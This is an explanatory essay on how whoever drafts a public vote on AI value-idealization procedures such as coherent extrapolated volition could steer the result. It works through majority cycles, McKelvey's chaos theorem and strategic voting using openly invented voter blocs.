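# Agenda-setting power in a public vote on how AI should idealize human values

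## What it would mean to vote on how values are idealized

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. It involves both choosing a goal and engineering a system that reliably pursues it. Choosing the goal gets harder as systems become more powerful, because the people who choose may be wrong about what matters and may get no second chance. Some proposals would have a very powerful AI serve people's *idealized* values instead of their current ones. Idealized values are the values people would hold if they knew more, had longer to think and reasoned better.

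An *idealization procedure* is a specified way of getting from people's present values to the values they would hold under better conditions of thought. Two procedures that start from the same people may end with different values. One suggested remedy for disagreement about procedures is to let the public choose one before anybody runs it. This would require a *menu* of procedures and a *ratification vote*, in which the public adopts one of them or rejects them all. It would also require a *drafter*, the person or body that decides what is on the menu, in what order and in what words. Political scientists call the options before the voters, together with their order and grouping, the *agenda*, and they have long known that whoever controls it can sometimes steer a result without changing anyone's mind. How far that would hold here, and whether voters could choose well before their own values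 have been idealized, depend first on what they would be choosing between.

### Why aim at idealized values

The simplest case comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A honours his request but leaves him without the diamond. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to ask for box A, from his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

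Missing information is the least serious problem with present preferences. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people want things that harm them, sometimes from ignorance and sometimes from addiction. They also have preferences about how other people live, and an AI that simply acted on these would restrict those people's freedom. Some preferences are malicious. And people who have had very little often come to accept it (Gabriel takes the point from the economist Amartya Sen), so an AI that served their stated wants would help keep them deprived.

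Values also change over time. Ancient Greeks in charge of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might have told it to maximize glorious deaths in battle. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry that restates and revises the 2004 proposal, uses this example to suggest that people today may be no better placed to instruct a superintelligence. Gabriel similarly argues that because past societies accepted grave injustices as normal and ours may be doing the same, it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality.

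The best-known proposal for idealizing human values is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI would do what humanity would wish with more knowledge and quicker minds, if people were also closer to "the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. "Extrapolated" means that the AI works out what those improved people would want, and "coherent" means that it acts only where their wishes agree. For example, it could act to prevent extinction, which nearly everyone would presumably want to avoid however much they learned, but it should not decide pizza toppings if people would still disagree about them.

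Yudkowsky gives three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the same person could end up wanting several different things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The greater any of these is, the less justified the AI is in acting on the extrapolation, especially when acting means causing something rather than preventing it. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand, the AI would have little reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI is supposed to stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

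Agreement in this sense differs from majority support. A strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. A ratification vote would normally give every ballot equal weight, so voters might use it to adopt a procedure that gives more weight to strong and clear preferences.

Idealizing people's values may not remove the cruel ones. Gabriel notes that, on David Hume's view, someone can be well informed and reason well about means while pursuing almost any end, including a cruel one. More demanding ideas of rationality would rule such ends out, but philosophers disagree about what those ideas require. In either case, somebody has to apply a corrective filter to what people are observed to want, and the filter does not come from the observations. In a vote on idealization procedures, voters would be choosing that filter.

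### What a procedure has to specify

"Do what we would want if we knew more" states an aim but doesn't specify a procedure that a machine could run. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, writing that the machinery takes in a description of the mind of a hypothetical person, Fred, does "something complicated", and produces a construal of Fred's volition. He adds that giving a process the right name doesn't make it the right process, since someone could give the same name to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. Before anyone could vote, a drafter would have to specify at least four missing parts of the procedure.

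A procedure for idealizing values must first specify what people would know. In Yudkowsky's example of Fred choosing between two boxes, Fred needs only one more fact. But Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is consulted about how to build one. This Fred would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and different possible versions of him would reach different answers. Arbital's standard is that people would know everything the AI knows. This apparently neutral standard doesn't specify the order in which people would encounter arguments. If that order affects their conclusions, a complete procedure has to specify it too.

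One choice is how long the idealized people would think. An extra week might be enough to find a better way to reach a banana, one of Yudkowsky's examples. Supporters of a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would secure its survival and then work out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible, have much longer periods in mind. The economist Robin Hanson, who opposes the plan, quotes figures from Toby Ord's "centuries (or more)" to William MacAskill's perhaps a million years in *‘Long Reflection’ Is Crazy Bad Idea*, on Overcoming Bias. More time allows people to find more errors, but those at the end of the process may seem like strangers to those who started it.

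A procedure must also specify whether people think alone or together. Yudkowsky argues that they should think together, because the person you would become by making every decision in a padded cell is a poor guide to who you would actually become, and because company is part of what makes people kinder. Company also exposes people to propaganda and fashion, and he allows that some social influences might not be worth including in the extrapolation. Somebody then has to decide which influences to leave out, or how the AI should choose them.

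The trade-off is easiest to see in the last blank, who checks the result. Arbital again uses the example of the Greeks. If they look at the output before the AI acts on it, they may be horrified to find no glorious deaths in it and overrule the process they built to correct them, but if they refuse on principle to look, a programming error may go unnoticed until it has destroyed their world. One compromise has a single person look and answer "proceed" or "stop", with no other information getting out after a "stop". Another gives an up-or-down vote to the *extrapolated* wishes of the project's contributors, so no living person judges the result. If the vote goes against the result, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would override everyone else if given unchecked power, and it shuts down if the second attempt also fails.

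Other blanks remain, including Seth Baum's question of whose views count, but varying these four is enough to produce procedures that a reasonable person could rank differently.

An expert may not be able to settle which procedure for idealizing values is correct. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Stefan Torges of Forethought (2026) argues that no single procedure is privileged, so if two of them give different answers, nothing further determines which to trust. Averaging across procedures raises the same problem, since there are also many ways to average. Even if every procedure agreed, he says, people would learn what they would eventually conclude, but not why that conclusion should bind them now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has also raised this doubt. People who think there are moral facts to discover can reply to the first argument that the better procedure is the one more likely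 to find those facts. They would still have to persuade everybody else which one that is, and Gabriel doubts that evidence and reason alone could do it.

A vote could let people who disagree about values choose a method for settling their disagreement. Two honest physicists may disagree about the mass of the electron and still agree on the experiment that should decide it. The Arbital entry presents CEV as a similar point of agreement for people with different values, and adds that agreement is easier before anyone has seen the answer. The analogy is imperfect because physicists share a well-tested method, whereas the method for idealizing values is itself in dispute. But people still have less reason to fight over a procedure when they do not yet know which one favours them.

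### Four procedures and three blocs

Suppose a menu lists four procedures. Under procedure A, the AI extrapolates each person's values separately and then aggregates the results. Under B, it extrapolates people's values together, modelling how they would argue with, teach and influence one another, and takes the view they arrive at. In both, living people see the result before the AI acts and can veto it but not amend it. Under C, an assembly of humans deliberates for decades with AI advisers, and its conclusions become the AI's goals without any extrapolation. D is the same as B but without the final check by living people.

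| Procedure | What people know | How long they think | Alone or together | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whatever the AI can supply to its model of each person | Far beyond a lifetime, in the model | Alone, then aggregated | Living people |
| B | As in A | As in A | Together, in the model | Living people |
| C | What advisers can teach real people | Decades | Together, in person | The assembly itself |
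| D | As in B | As in B | Together, in the model | No living person |

Coherent extrapolated volition is closest to B, or to D if nobody looks at the output. Torges's argument supports C. He separates learning, which AI can speed up enormously, from "becoming", the change in a person's values that comes only from living through the reasons for it. An AI might report that after enough reflection you would care above all about some crystalline structure, but hearing this would not make you care about it. On this view, A, B and D all skip becoming, which gives a change of values its authority. A defender of A or B could reply that decades of human deliberation have their own distortions, and that assembly members die, tire and make deals.

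The voters fall into three blocs. These are invented figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and no survey stands behind them.

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | D | C |
| 31% | B | D | C | A |
| 29% | C | A | B | D |

People could plausibly hold these rankings. The 40% want their own considered views to count undiluted and trust a committee least. The 31% think moral growth is social and object most to extrapolating people in isolation. The 29% want human beings to do the thinking themselves. Their second choice is to keep individuals separate, and they object most to an unchecked machine verdict. Every voter prefers B to D.

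A *head-to-head majority* vote compares two options by counting how many voters rank each above the other. A beats B by 69% to 31%, because the first and third blocs both rank it higher. A *Condorcet winner*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, is an option that beats every other option in this way. On a menu of A, B and D, procedure A is the Condorcet winner, since it also beats D by 69% to 31%. With C back on the menu, the voters' rankings are the same, but A is no longer the Condorcet winner because C beats it by 60% to 40%.

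The outcome also depends on whether voters look ahead. Suppose they choose between A and B first, and then between the winner and C. Under *sincere voting*, people vote at each step for the option they prefer. A wins the first step but then loses to C, the largest bloc's last choice. Under *strategic voting*, people consider how each vote affects the later ones. The 40% could foresee that A would lose to C and back B at the first step instead. B would then beat A by 71% to 29% and C by the same margin, giving the 40% their second choice. To do this, they would need a fair idea of how the other blocs rank the options, and few real electorates have ranked options like these.

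### Where the drafter acts

A ratification vote would pass through four stages, and the drafter has a hand in each, although only the first two are openly drafting.

In the first, the drafter chooses which procedures go on the menu, for example by leaving C off or by including D even though no voter prefers it to B. Someone also has to set the *fallback*, which is what happens if nothing on the menu is adopted. Each procedure then needs enough detail to run, so the drafter fills in the four blanks above or chooses to leave some vague.

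The ballot's wording could also affect the result. A ballot could describe D as "humanity's considered judgment, carried out without interference" or as "an AI acts on its own prediction of what people would think, and nobody checks". Neither description is false. Voters who are new to the idea will have little besides the ballot text to go on, so wording could matter more here than on a familiar question such as a tax.

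At the third stage, the public votes. The drafter has at most one ballot, like everyone else, but the order and grouping are already fixed. In the two-step vote above, sincere voters end up with C because the first vote is between A and B. If the first vote had been between B and C, B would have won it by 71% to 29% and then lost to A.

Finally, somebody carries out the winning procedure. After an ordinary referendum on a law, courts and later parliaments fill gaps in the text and can undo mistakes. Here engineers, or the AI itself, would fill the gaps. If B's text has people "grow up together" without specifying which social influences to leave out, whoever decides that will be completing the text after the vote. A and B still give living people a chance to stop the result, but under D the vote may be the last human decision in the process.

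### How close anyone has come to proposing one

Gabriel's argument for endorsement is the nearest thing in the academic literature. He builds on Mahendra Prasad's idea that an AI's decisions come in tiers of authority. Designers can delegate the rules for low-level goals. The top tier, which Gabriel calls the AI's "constitution", fixes its fundamental goals and internal governance. It needs stronger approval, and voting is one familiar way to get it. Some theorists think votes tend to produce better group decisions. Majority rule also leaves more people living under rules they have endorsed, and equal votes treat people as equals. Gabriel particularly emphasizes legitimacy. A principle may be justified even if nobody has agreed to it, but he thinks it may need actual agreement to be binding when a system acts on a national or global scale.

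Gabriel acknowledges that this leaves open how to vote. He asks which voting process to use, in what forum, and whether individuals or states should vote, and he concedes that the paradoxes of voting theory could return at that level and threaten a regress. He also wants the process to give no party an arbitrary advantage, and a powerful drafter would arguably have one.

Gabriel's voters, however, would be approving principles rather than procedures. People voting for "AI must respect human rights" can argue about what the words mean, but they have some idea of what they are voting for, whereas nobody knows what procedure B would produce. Gabriel's case for legitimacy still applies fairly well to a vote on B, but his suggestion that public debate could sort good proposals from bad applies less well, because the debaters would have no results to compare.

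Work from 2026 deals more directly with how values are idealized but less with public voting. Torges describes the choice among reflective processes almost exactly as a menu of options. A person who hands decisions to an AI must still choose between one that serves their present values and one that serves the values they would come to hold. He treats this mainly as a problem for the person choosing and doesn't describe an election. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants the written constitutions of AI models to commit them to the true moral theory if there is one, and otherwise to a reasonable compromise. The compromise would work like a parliament in which each theory gets seats in proportion to the share of ideally reflective humans who would end up holding it. If half of them would end up as totalists, who judge a population by its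 total welfare, totalism would get half the seats.

That essay also contains the most direct argument against holding a vote at all. It argues that, on several plausible views, a way of deciding is desirable because it produces good decisions, and democratic input is secondary when the stakes are this large. But someone has to define "ideally reflective" before the parliament can be seated, and A, B and C are three different possible definitions. The proposal therefore leaves whoever builds the system to make the choice that a ratification vote would put to the public.

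Political debate is still about whether advanced AI development should continue. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November 2026 that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Some AI companies have asked for public input, but on how their current models should behave. As of that month, no plan by any government, company or international body to hold a vote on idealization procedures was publicly known, so evidence on how a drafter could influence such a vote has to come from voting theory and from votes on other subjects.

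## Majority cycles and the chaos theorem

The majorities in the running example form a cycle, so a drafter can decide the result without changing anyone's ranking. Four procedures make six head-to-head votes possible, and the blocs' rankings determine the winner of each.

| Vote | Who backs the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | The 40% and the 29% | A wins 69–31 |
| B against C | The 40% and the 31% | B wins 71–29 |
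| C against A | The 31% and the 29% | C wins 60–40 |
| A against D | The 40% and the 29% | A wins 69–31 |
| B against D | Everyone | B wins 100–0 |
| D against C | The 40% and the 31% | D wins 71–29 |

Majorities prefer procedure A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a *majority cycle*. No procedure on the menu is a Condorcet winner, because each loses at least one head-to-head vote.

Nicolas de Condorcet described the pattern in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a version in which a third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third ranks y above z above x, and the rest rank z above x above y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x. The paradox is that every individual has a consistent ranking but the majority does not. Without D, the running example has the same three rankings, but the blocs are unequal in size.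 The cycle still occurs so long as no bloc exceeds half the public, because any two blocs can outvote the third, and each pair agrees on one comparison that the third disputes.

### How the order of voting picks the winner

In the two-step votes on A, B and C described earlier, sincere voters ended up with C when A and B met first, and with A when B and C met first. If A and C meet first, C wins that vote but then loses to B. Whichever option enters last wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost in the first vote.

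Adding D at the end makes the order A, B, C, D. A beats B by 69% to 31%, C beats A by 60% to 40%, and D beats C by 71% to 29%. The public therefore adopts D, the procedure with no final check by living people, even though every voter prefers B to D. This happens even though everyone votes for the option they prefer at each step, because B loses to A in the first vote and voters never choose between B and D.

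Economists say that B *Pareto-dominates* D, meaning that at least one person prefers B and nobody prefers D. Avoiding a Pareto-dominated outcome is about the weakest requirement one can place on a voting procedure, and this procedure fails it by ending on D.

Four options allow twelve different agendas of this kind, because the order of the first two does not matter. If voters are sincere, A wins under five of these agendas, B under three, C under three, and D under one. D can also change the outcome when it loses. In the order C, A, B, the winner is B. If the drafter inserts D straight after C, then D beats C, A beats D, and A beats B. A drafter who favours A can therefore benefit from adding D, even though nobody ranks it first.

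### When a cycle cannot occur

Some kinds of disagreement never produce a cycle. Suppose the procedures differed only in how long the idealized people think, and each voter had a favourite length and liked other lengths less the further they were from it in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) sets out the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black proved for this case in the 1940s. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite length beats every other. A drafter could leave that length off the menu, but if it were included and people voted sincerely, it would win whatever the order of votes.

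The running example does not fit on such a line. When three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. But if we leave out D, the 40% rank C last, the 31% rank A last and the 29% rank B last, so none of the three can be the middle one. This is to be expected, because idealization procedures differ in more than one respect.

Two such differences are enough to change the theory. Let *x* measure how far a procedure may depart from people's present values, and *y* how far it extrapolates people jointly. Both scales can go below zero. A procedure with a strongly negative *y* would extrapolate people separately and also remove influence they have already had on one another. Three new blocs each make up a third of the public. The cautious bloc's favourite procedure, or *ideal point*, is at (0, 0), the bold bloc's is at (4, 0) and the sociable bloc's is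 at (2, 3). Each bloc prefers whichever of two procedures is closer to its ideal point in a straight line.

Charles Plott worked out in 1967 when a space like this contains a point that no other point beats. In Miller's statement of the condition, for an odd number of voters who judge by distance, one voter's ideal point is the unbeaten point, and the other voters form pairs whose ideal points lie on opposite sides of it, on a straight line through it. Any move away from that point displeases the central voter and pleases at most one member of each pair, so it cannot get a majority. Later work corrected the condition slightly for cases where several voters share the central ideal point. The others then need not pair off exactly, as long as every line through the centre has fewer than half of all ideal points on each side.

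If we treat each bloc as a single voter, Plott's condition requires one bloc's ideal point to lie on the line segment between the other two. The three ideal points form a triangle, so for every procedure on the plane there is another that a majority prefers. If the sociable bloc's ideal point were at (2, 0), midway between the others, it would be unbeatable, but at (2, 0.1) another procedure would beat it.

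The condition still applies when the public is large. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) extended it to a continuous spread of voters in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*. For a point to be an equilibrium, the share of the public that wants to move in any given range of directions must equal the share that wants to move in exactly the opposite range. Putting limits on the scales, as any real menu would have to, is not enough to avoid the condition either. Matthews (1980) derived necessary conditions for a bounded region, including its edge, in *Pairwise Symmetry Conditions for Voting Equilibria*, and most of them also imply that voters' wishes balance in pairs.

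### McKelvey's theorem

If no point is unbeaten, one might still hope that the cycles stay within a small area, so that majorities chase one another around the middle and never stray far. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved otherwise. His theorem has these conditions:

- the options fill a space of two or more dimensions;
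- each voter has an ideal point and always prefers the closer of two options;
- simple majorities decide between each pair;
- no option is unbeaten.

Then, for any two options *x* and *y*, there is a finite chain of options *x* = *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ = *y* in which a majority prefers each option to the one before it. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) calls this property "global intransitivity". Because *x* and *y* can be any two options, another chain leads back from *y* to *x*, and the whole space forms one cycle. Political scientists usually call this result the chaos theorem.

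Three votes on the plane are enough to illustrate the theorem. The procedure in force starts at (2, 1), a reasonable compromise inside the triangle, and the drafter proposes three replacements in turn. The table gives each bloc's distance from the procedure in force, so a bloc prefers smaller numbers.

| Procedure | Cautious bloc | Bold bloc | Sociable bloc | Who voted for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
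| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 | Starting point |
| (0.2, 2.2) | 2.21 | 4.39 | 1.97 | Cautious and sociable |
| (3.4, 4.3) | 5.48 | 4.34 | 1.91 | Bold and sociable |
| (3.4, −4.2) | 5.40 | 4.24 | 7.33 | Cautious and bold |

Two thirds of the public approved each change, but all three blocs ended up much further from what they wanted. The cautious bloc's distance from its ideal rose from 2.24 to 5.40, the bold bloc's from 2.24 to 4.24, and the sociable bloc's from 2.00 to 7.33.

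The drafter finds each proposal by reflecting the current procedure across the straight line through two blocs' ideal points. The procedure and its mirror image are equally far from each of those points, so both blocs are indifferent between them. If the drafter proposes a point just short of the image, both blocs gain slightly, however much the third loses. Reflecting (2, 1) across the line through the cautious and sociable ideal points gives about (0.15, 2.23), so the drafter proposes (0.2, 2.2). Reflecting that across the line through the bold and sociable ideal points gives about (3.43, 4.35), so the drafter proposes (3.4, 4.3). The last step is the easiest to check, because the line through the cautious and bold ideal points is the horizontal axis. The image of (3.4, 4.3) is (3.4, −4.3), so the drafter proposes (3.4, −4.2), which is slightly nearer to both ideal points.

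The trick also works with more voters, and the blog post *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* demonstrates it with five. The drafter draws a line with the current policy on one side and three of the voters either on the line or on the other side. The drafter then proposes a point directly across the line from the current policy and slightly closer to the line. All three voters prefer the new point, and the drafter can draw another line to win over a different three.

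A drafter can gain by leading the public to (3.4, −4.2), which nobody likes, because almost any proposal beats it. Suppose the drafter belongs to the cautious bloc and wants (0, 0). That proposal would lose a direct vote against the starting point (2, 1), since only the cautious bloc is closer to it. But if the three votes above came first, a fourth vote between (0, 0) and (3.4, −4.2) would be unanimous for (0, 0). A drafter from the bold or sociable bloc could get that bloc's ideal point in the same way. McKelvey's proof, in Miller's account, uses broadly the same method. A chain of votes leads outward until the public reaches a point so bad that a majority prefers the target.

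### How many votes it takes

The theorem sets no limit on the number of votes, which matters a great deal to a real drafter. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) relates this number to a circle called the *yolk*. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The median lines all pass through one point only if Plott's condition holds, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches them all. Its radius therefore measures how far the electorate is from having an unbeaten option.

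One vote can take the outcome at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre. For the three blocs, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle. Its centre is at about (2, 1.07) and its radius is 1.07, so the limit is 2.14 per vote. The path above started 0.07 from the centre and moved out to 2.13, 3.52 and 5.45. If the sociable bloc's ideal point moved down to (2, 0.1), every option could still be beaten and McKelvey's theorem would still apply, but the radius would fall to about 0.05. A drafter who started at (2, 1) would then need more than forty votes to get 5.45 from the new centre.

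Moving policy towards the centre is far easier. Feld and colleagues show that a drafter needs at most two votes to reach any point closer to the centre than the current policy, whatever the size of the yolk. They expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of voters' ideal points, particularly when there are many voters. If they are right, the three tight blocs in the example make the drafter's work unusually easy, and it would be harder to lead a large and varied public to an extreme policy.

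### More general versions

McKelvey's first theorem assumes, for convenience, that voters judge options by straight-line distance. Real voters may not. A voter might care much more about how far a procedure departs from present values than about whether it extrapolates people together. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) drops this assumption and requires only that voters' preferences be continuous (a tiny change in an option never causes a sudden jump in how much they like it) and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The cycle still covers virtually the whole space unless its boundary meets extremely restrictive conditions, and agendas made of pairwise votes can still reach Pareto-dominated options. The result applies to simple majority rule and to any other rule under which one camp can always carry the vote, however the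 voters divide into two camps. A two-thirds requirement doesn't qualify, because neither camp can win on a 60–40 split.

McKelvey's theorem and Norman Schofield's, which some writers treat as one, differ in the kind of movement they allow. McKelvey's drafter can jump across the plane, as in the third vote above. Schofield's *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978) deals with continuous paths. Miller explains that in two dimensions such a path stays essentially within the Pareto set, the options that no other option Pareto-dominates. For the three blocs, this set is the triangle. If a procedure moves gradually from (3.4, 4.3) down to (3.4, −4.2), the cautious and bold blocs both gain until it reaches the horizontal axis, and both lose after that. They would vote for a direct jump to (3.4, −4.2) but against the small steps below the axis.

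Adding dimensions removes much of this protection. *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield, 1983) showed that, with an odd number of voters and smooth preferences, there is almost never an unbeaten option in two or more dimensions. In three or more, majority cycles almost always come arbitrarily close to every point. With an even number of voters, these thresholds rise to three and four dimensions. A menu whose procedures varied in all four respects listed earlier would meet both thresholds in either case.

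### What the drafter would need

McKelvey concluded that a drafter who knew all the voters' preferences could lead them to any outcome. Feld and colleagues describe the conditions this requires, and note that McKelvey had recognized most of the limitations but not explored them. A single ballot on a short list of options would meet some of these conditions much better than others.

The agenda setter's plan works only if voters are sincere at every step. Many probably would be in a ratification vote, because few would know the other blocs' rankings well enough to spoil the plan by voting strategically.

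The drafter also needs many rounds of comparison, and a single ballot allows at most a few. If voters rank all four procedures and officials then compare them pair by pair, D wins when the order is A, B, C, D. But four options allow only three comparisons in such a sequence, far too few for a long path. If voters instead mark one favourite and the procedure with the most votes wins, there is no sequence to arrange, and A wins with 40%.

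McKelvey's drafter can invent any option between rounds. With a printed menu, the drafter has to write the options before voting starts, and the public can read one as strange as (3.4, −4.2) and ask what it is for. Even a loose rule against extreme proposals would have a large effect. Feld and colleagues work through a numerical case in which the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 units from the policy it would replace. A drafter already 30 units from the centre can then move outward by at most 0.2 units per vote, a tenth of the two-radius maximum that applies without the rule.

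Perhaps the least realistic requirement is precision. In the first vote on the plane, the cautious and sociable blocs each gain about 0.03, while the bold bloc loses 2.15. The drafter has to know where every ideal point lies to calculate such a precise proposal, and the voters have to notice the tiny improvement and act on it. People are unlikely to have preferences that exact about procedures nobody has ever run. If voters ignored small gains, the drafter would have to stop further short of each mirror image and would make less progress.

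Finally, the drafter succeeds only if nobody can bring back an earlier option. At the end of the path on the plane, a motion to return to (2, 1) would pass unanimously, and so would a motion to replace D with B in the running example. The drafter must therefore be able to stop the voting at the right moment. A ratification vote would make this almost automatic, because it closes when an option wins. Once an AI starts to act under D, there may be no later vote at which to propose B.

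The theorem proves that a path exists, but not that anyone could find it or would take it. In the years after McKelvey's papers, many political scientists read more into it. In *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) describe colleagues who thought a science of politics was impossible if "anything can happen" under majority rule, and others who were much less worried. Miller, writing more than thirty years later, points out that actual political processes look fairly predictable and stable. The theorem doesn't show how common cycles are in practice, so that has to be studied empirically.

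A short menu removes most of the freedom that McKelvey's drafter has, but it also makes the drafter's calculations much easier. To elect D in the running example, a drafter needs to know only that A beats B, C beats A and D beats C. The closest of these votes is 60–40, so an ordinary opinion poll would be accurate enough if voters had settled views about the four procedures and kept them until the ballot.

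## What strategic voters and fixed procedures take away from the drafter

A drafter can use a poll to work out how to elect D, but if someone publishes the poll, everyone else can work it out too. The order A, B, C, D leads to D only because people vote at each step for the option they like better. Voters who know the order and which procedure beats which can instead reason back from the final vote, which game theorists call *backward induction*.

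Nothing follows the final vote, so everyone backs the option they prefer. A or B would beat D in that vote, but C would lose to it, so choosing C in the second vote means choosing D. If the second vote is between A and C, the real choice is between A and D, and A wins by 69% to 31%. The 29% who like C best vote against it because a win for C would lead to D, their last choice. If the second vote is between B and C, the real choice is between B and D, and everyone votes for B. Whichever of A and B wins the first vote will therefore win overall, and A wins that vote by 69% to 31%. Strategic voters thus end up with A under the same order of votes that leads sincere voters to D.

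Of the twelve possible orders, strategic voters elect A in six, B in three, C in three and D in none. The result depends only on which procedure enters last.

| Procedure that enters last | Strategic voters elect |
|---|---|
| A | C |
| B | A |
| C | B |
| D | A |

Entering last is an advantage when sincere voters choose among A, B and C, but strategic voters elect the last procedure to enter only if it beats every other one head to head.

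### Why strategic voters never elect D

Nicholas Miller found the general reason in 1980, and his *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (2006) revisits the definition of covering. One option *covers* another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. D beats only C, and B beats both C and D, so B covers D. A also beats D but does not cover it, because A loses to C. The *uncovered set* consists of the options that no other option covers, which here are A, B and C.

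A quick way of finding the winner helps show why an option outside this set cannot win. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, gives one based on a theorem by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast. We start with the option that enters last and work backward, keeping each earlier option only if it beats every option kept so far. The last option kept is the winner. For the order A, B, C, D, we keep D, drop C because it loses to D, and then keep B and A, so A wins.

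D cannot win under any order that includes B. To win, D would have to beat every other option on the kept list. B beats D and everything D beats, so B would have earned a place on that list when its turn came. D would then have to beat B, which it does not.

The same argument rules out any option that everyone likes less than another option on the menu. If everyone prefers B to D, any majority that prefers D to some third option also prefers B to that option, so B covers D.

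### What the drafter can still choose

When voters are strategic, the drafter can no longer get D, but can still get A, B or C by choosing which procedure enters last. If one option beats all the others head to head, strategic voters elect it whatever order the options enter in. Banks proved that otherwise at least three options can win, depending on the order.

Some uncovered options cannot win under any order, however. Banks showed that an option can win under some order only if it is at the top of a complete chain. In a *chain*, each option beats all those below it, and the chain is complete if adding any other option would create a cycle. A is at the top of the complete chain A, B, D, since adding C would create a cycle. The chain with D above C is incomplete because B can be added on top. The options at the top of complete chains make up what is now called the *Banks set*. In the running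 example it is the same as the uncovered set, but Banks gives a case with nine options in which six are uncovered and only five can win.

These results protect voters only from options that another option on the menu covers. If the drafter leaves B off, the remaining majorities prefer A to D, D to C and C to A. D is now part of a cycle and nothing covers it. If the drafter has A and D meet first and the winner meet C, strategic voters can see that A would lose to C and that D would beat C, so the first vote is in effect a choice between C and D. D wins it by 71% to 29%, then beats C by the same margin. By looking ahead, voters have ended up with the procedure that has no final check by living people. A drafter who wants D and faces strategic voters should therefore work on the list of options rather than the order.

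This trick would fail if anyone could add to the menu. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, study what happens when any voter may propose another option and everyone foresees how the others will respond. If votes are taken in sequence, the outcome is always in the Banks set of all possible options, including those nobody has proposed. D is not in that set when B is available, so somebody would have a reason to put B back.

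### How far strategic voters can be led

The plane of possible procedures from the previous section has infinitely many points, and the drafter can put only a few on the agenda. Only the procedure already in force is certain to be included. Shepsle and Weingast built their main result around that fact in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (conference paper 1981, journal article 1984). If the drafter has to announce the whole agenda before voting starts, and voters look ahead, the outcome cannot be any point that the procedure in force covers. A drafter who may propose something new after each vote escapes this limit, since voters cannot look ahead to proposals they have not seen.

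Those points can be roughly located using the yolk, because one majority vote can move the outcome at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre. Suppose that *y* is more than four radii further out than *x*. Everything *y* beats must then be more than two radii further out than *x*, so *x* beats all of it and therefore covers *y*. *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* (McKelvey, 1986) used this kind of reasoning to show that the whole uncovered set lies within four yolk radii of the centre. It also found that the set contains the results of two-candidate elections in a large electorate and of bargaining in small committees, so the limit applies to more than one procedure.

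For the cautious, bold and sociable blocs, the yolk has a radius of 1.07 and the procedure in force at (2, 1) is almost at its centre, so strategic voters cannot end up more than about 4.35 from the centre. Sincere voters reached (3.4, −4.2) in three votes, but strategic voters cannot reach that point because it is 5.45 from the centre.

That still leaves the drafter a lot of power. Suppose again that the drafter belongs to the cautious bloc and wants (0, 0), which would lose a direct vote against (2, 1). The drafter announces that (0, 0) will meet (2, 1) and that the winner will meet (0.2, 2.2). In the final vote, (0.2, 2.2) would beat (2, 1) with the support of the cautious and sociable blocs, but it would lose to (0, 0), which the cautious and bold blocs prefer. The bold bloc much prefers (2, 1), which is only 2.24 from its ideal point, but it can see that a vote for (2, 1) would lead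 to (0.2, 2.2), which is 4.39 away. Because it looks ahead, it votes for (0, 0), which is 4 away, and the drafter gets exactly what the cautious bloc wants.

Feld and colleagues note that Shepsle and Weingast also thought a drafter could usually get close to their own favourite, and that Shepsle and Weingast's examples had only three voters. A rule common in British and American legislatures, that the procedure in force must enter last, does more to protect the three blocs. Any replacement then has to beat that procedure directly, regardless of earlier votes. Under this rule, the cautious drafter could do little better than (0.9, 1.35), which is still 1.62 from the bloc's ideal point.

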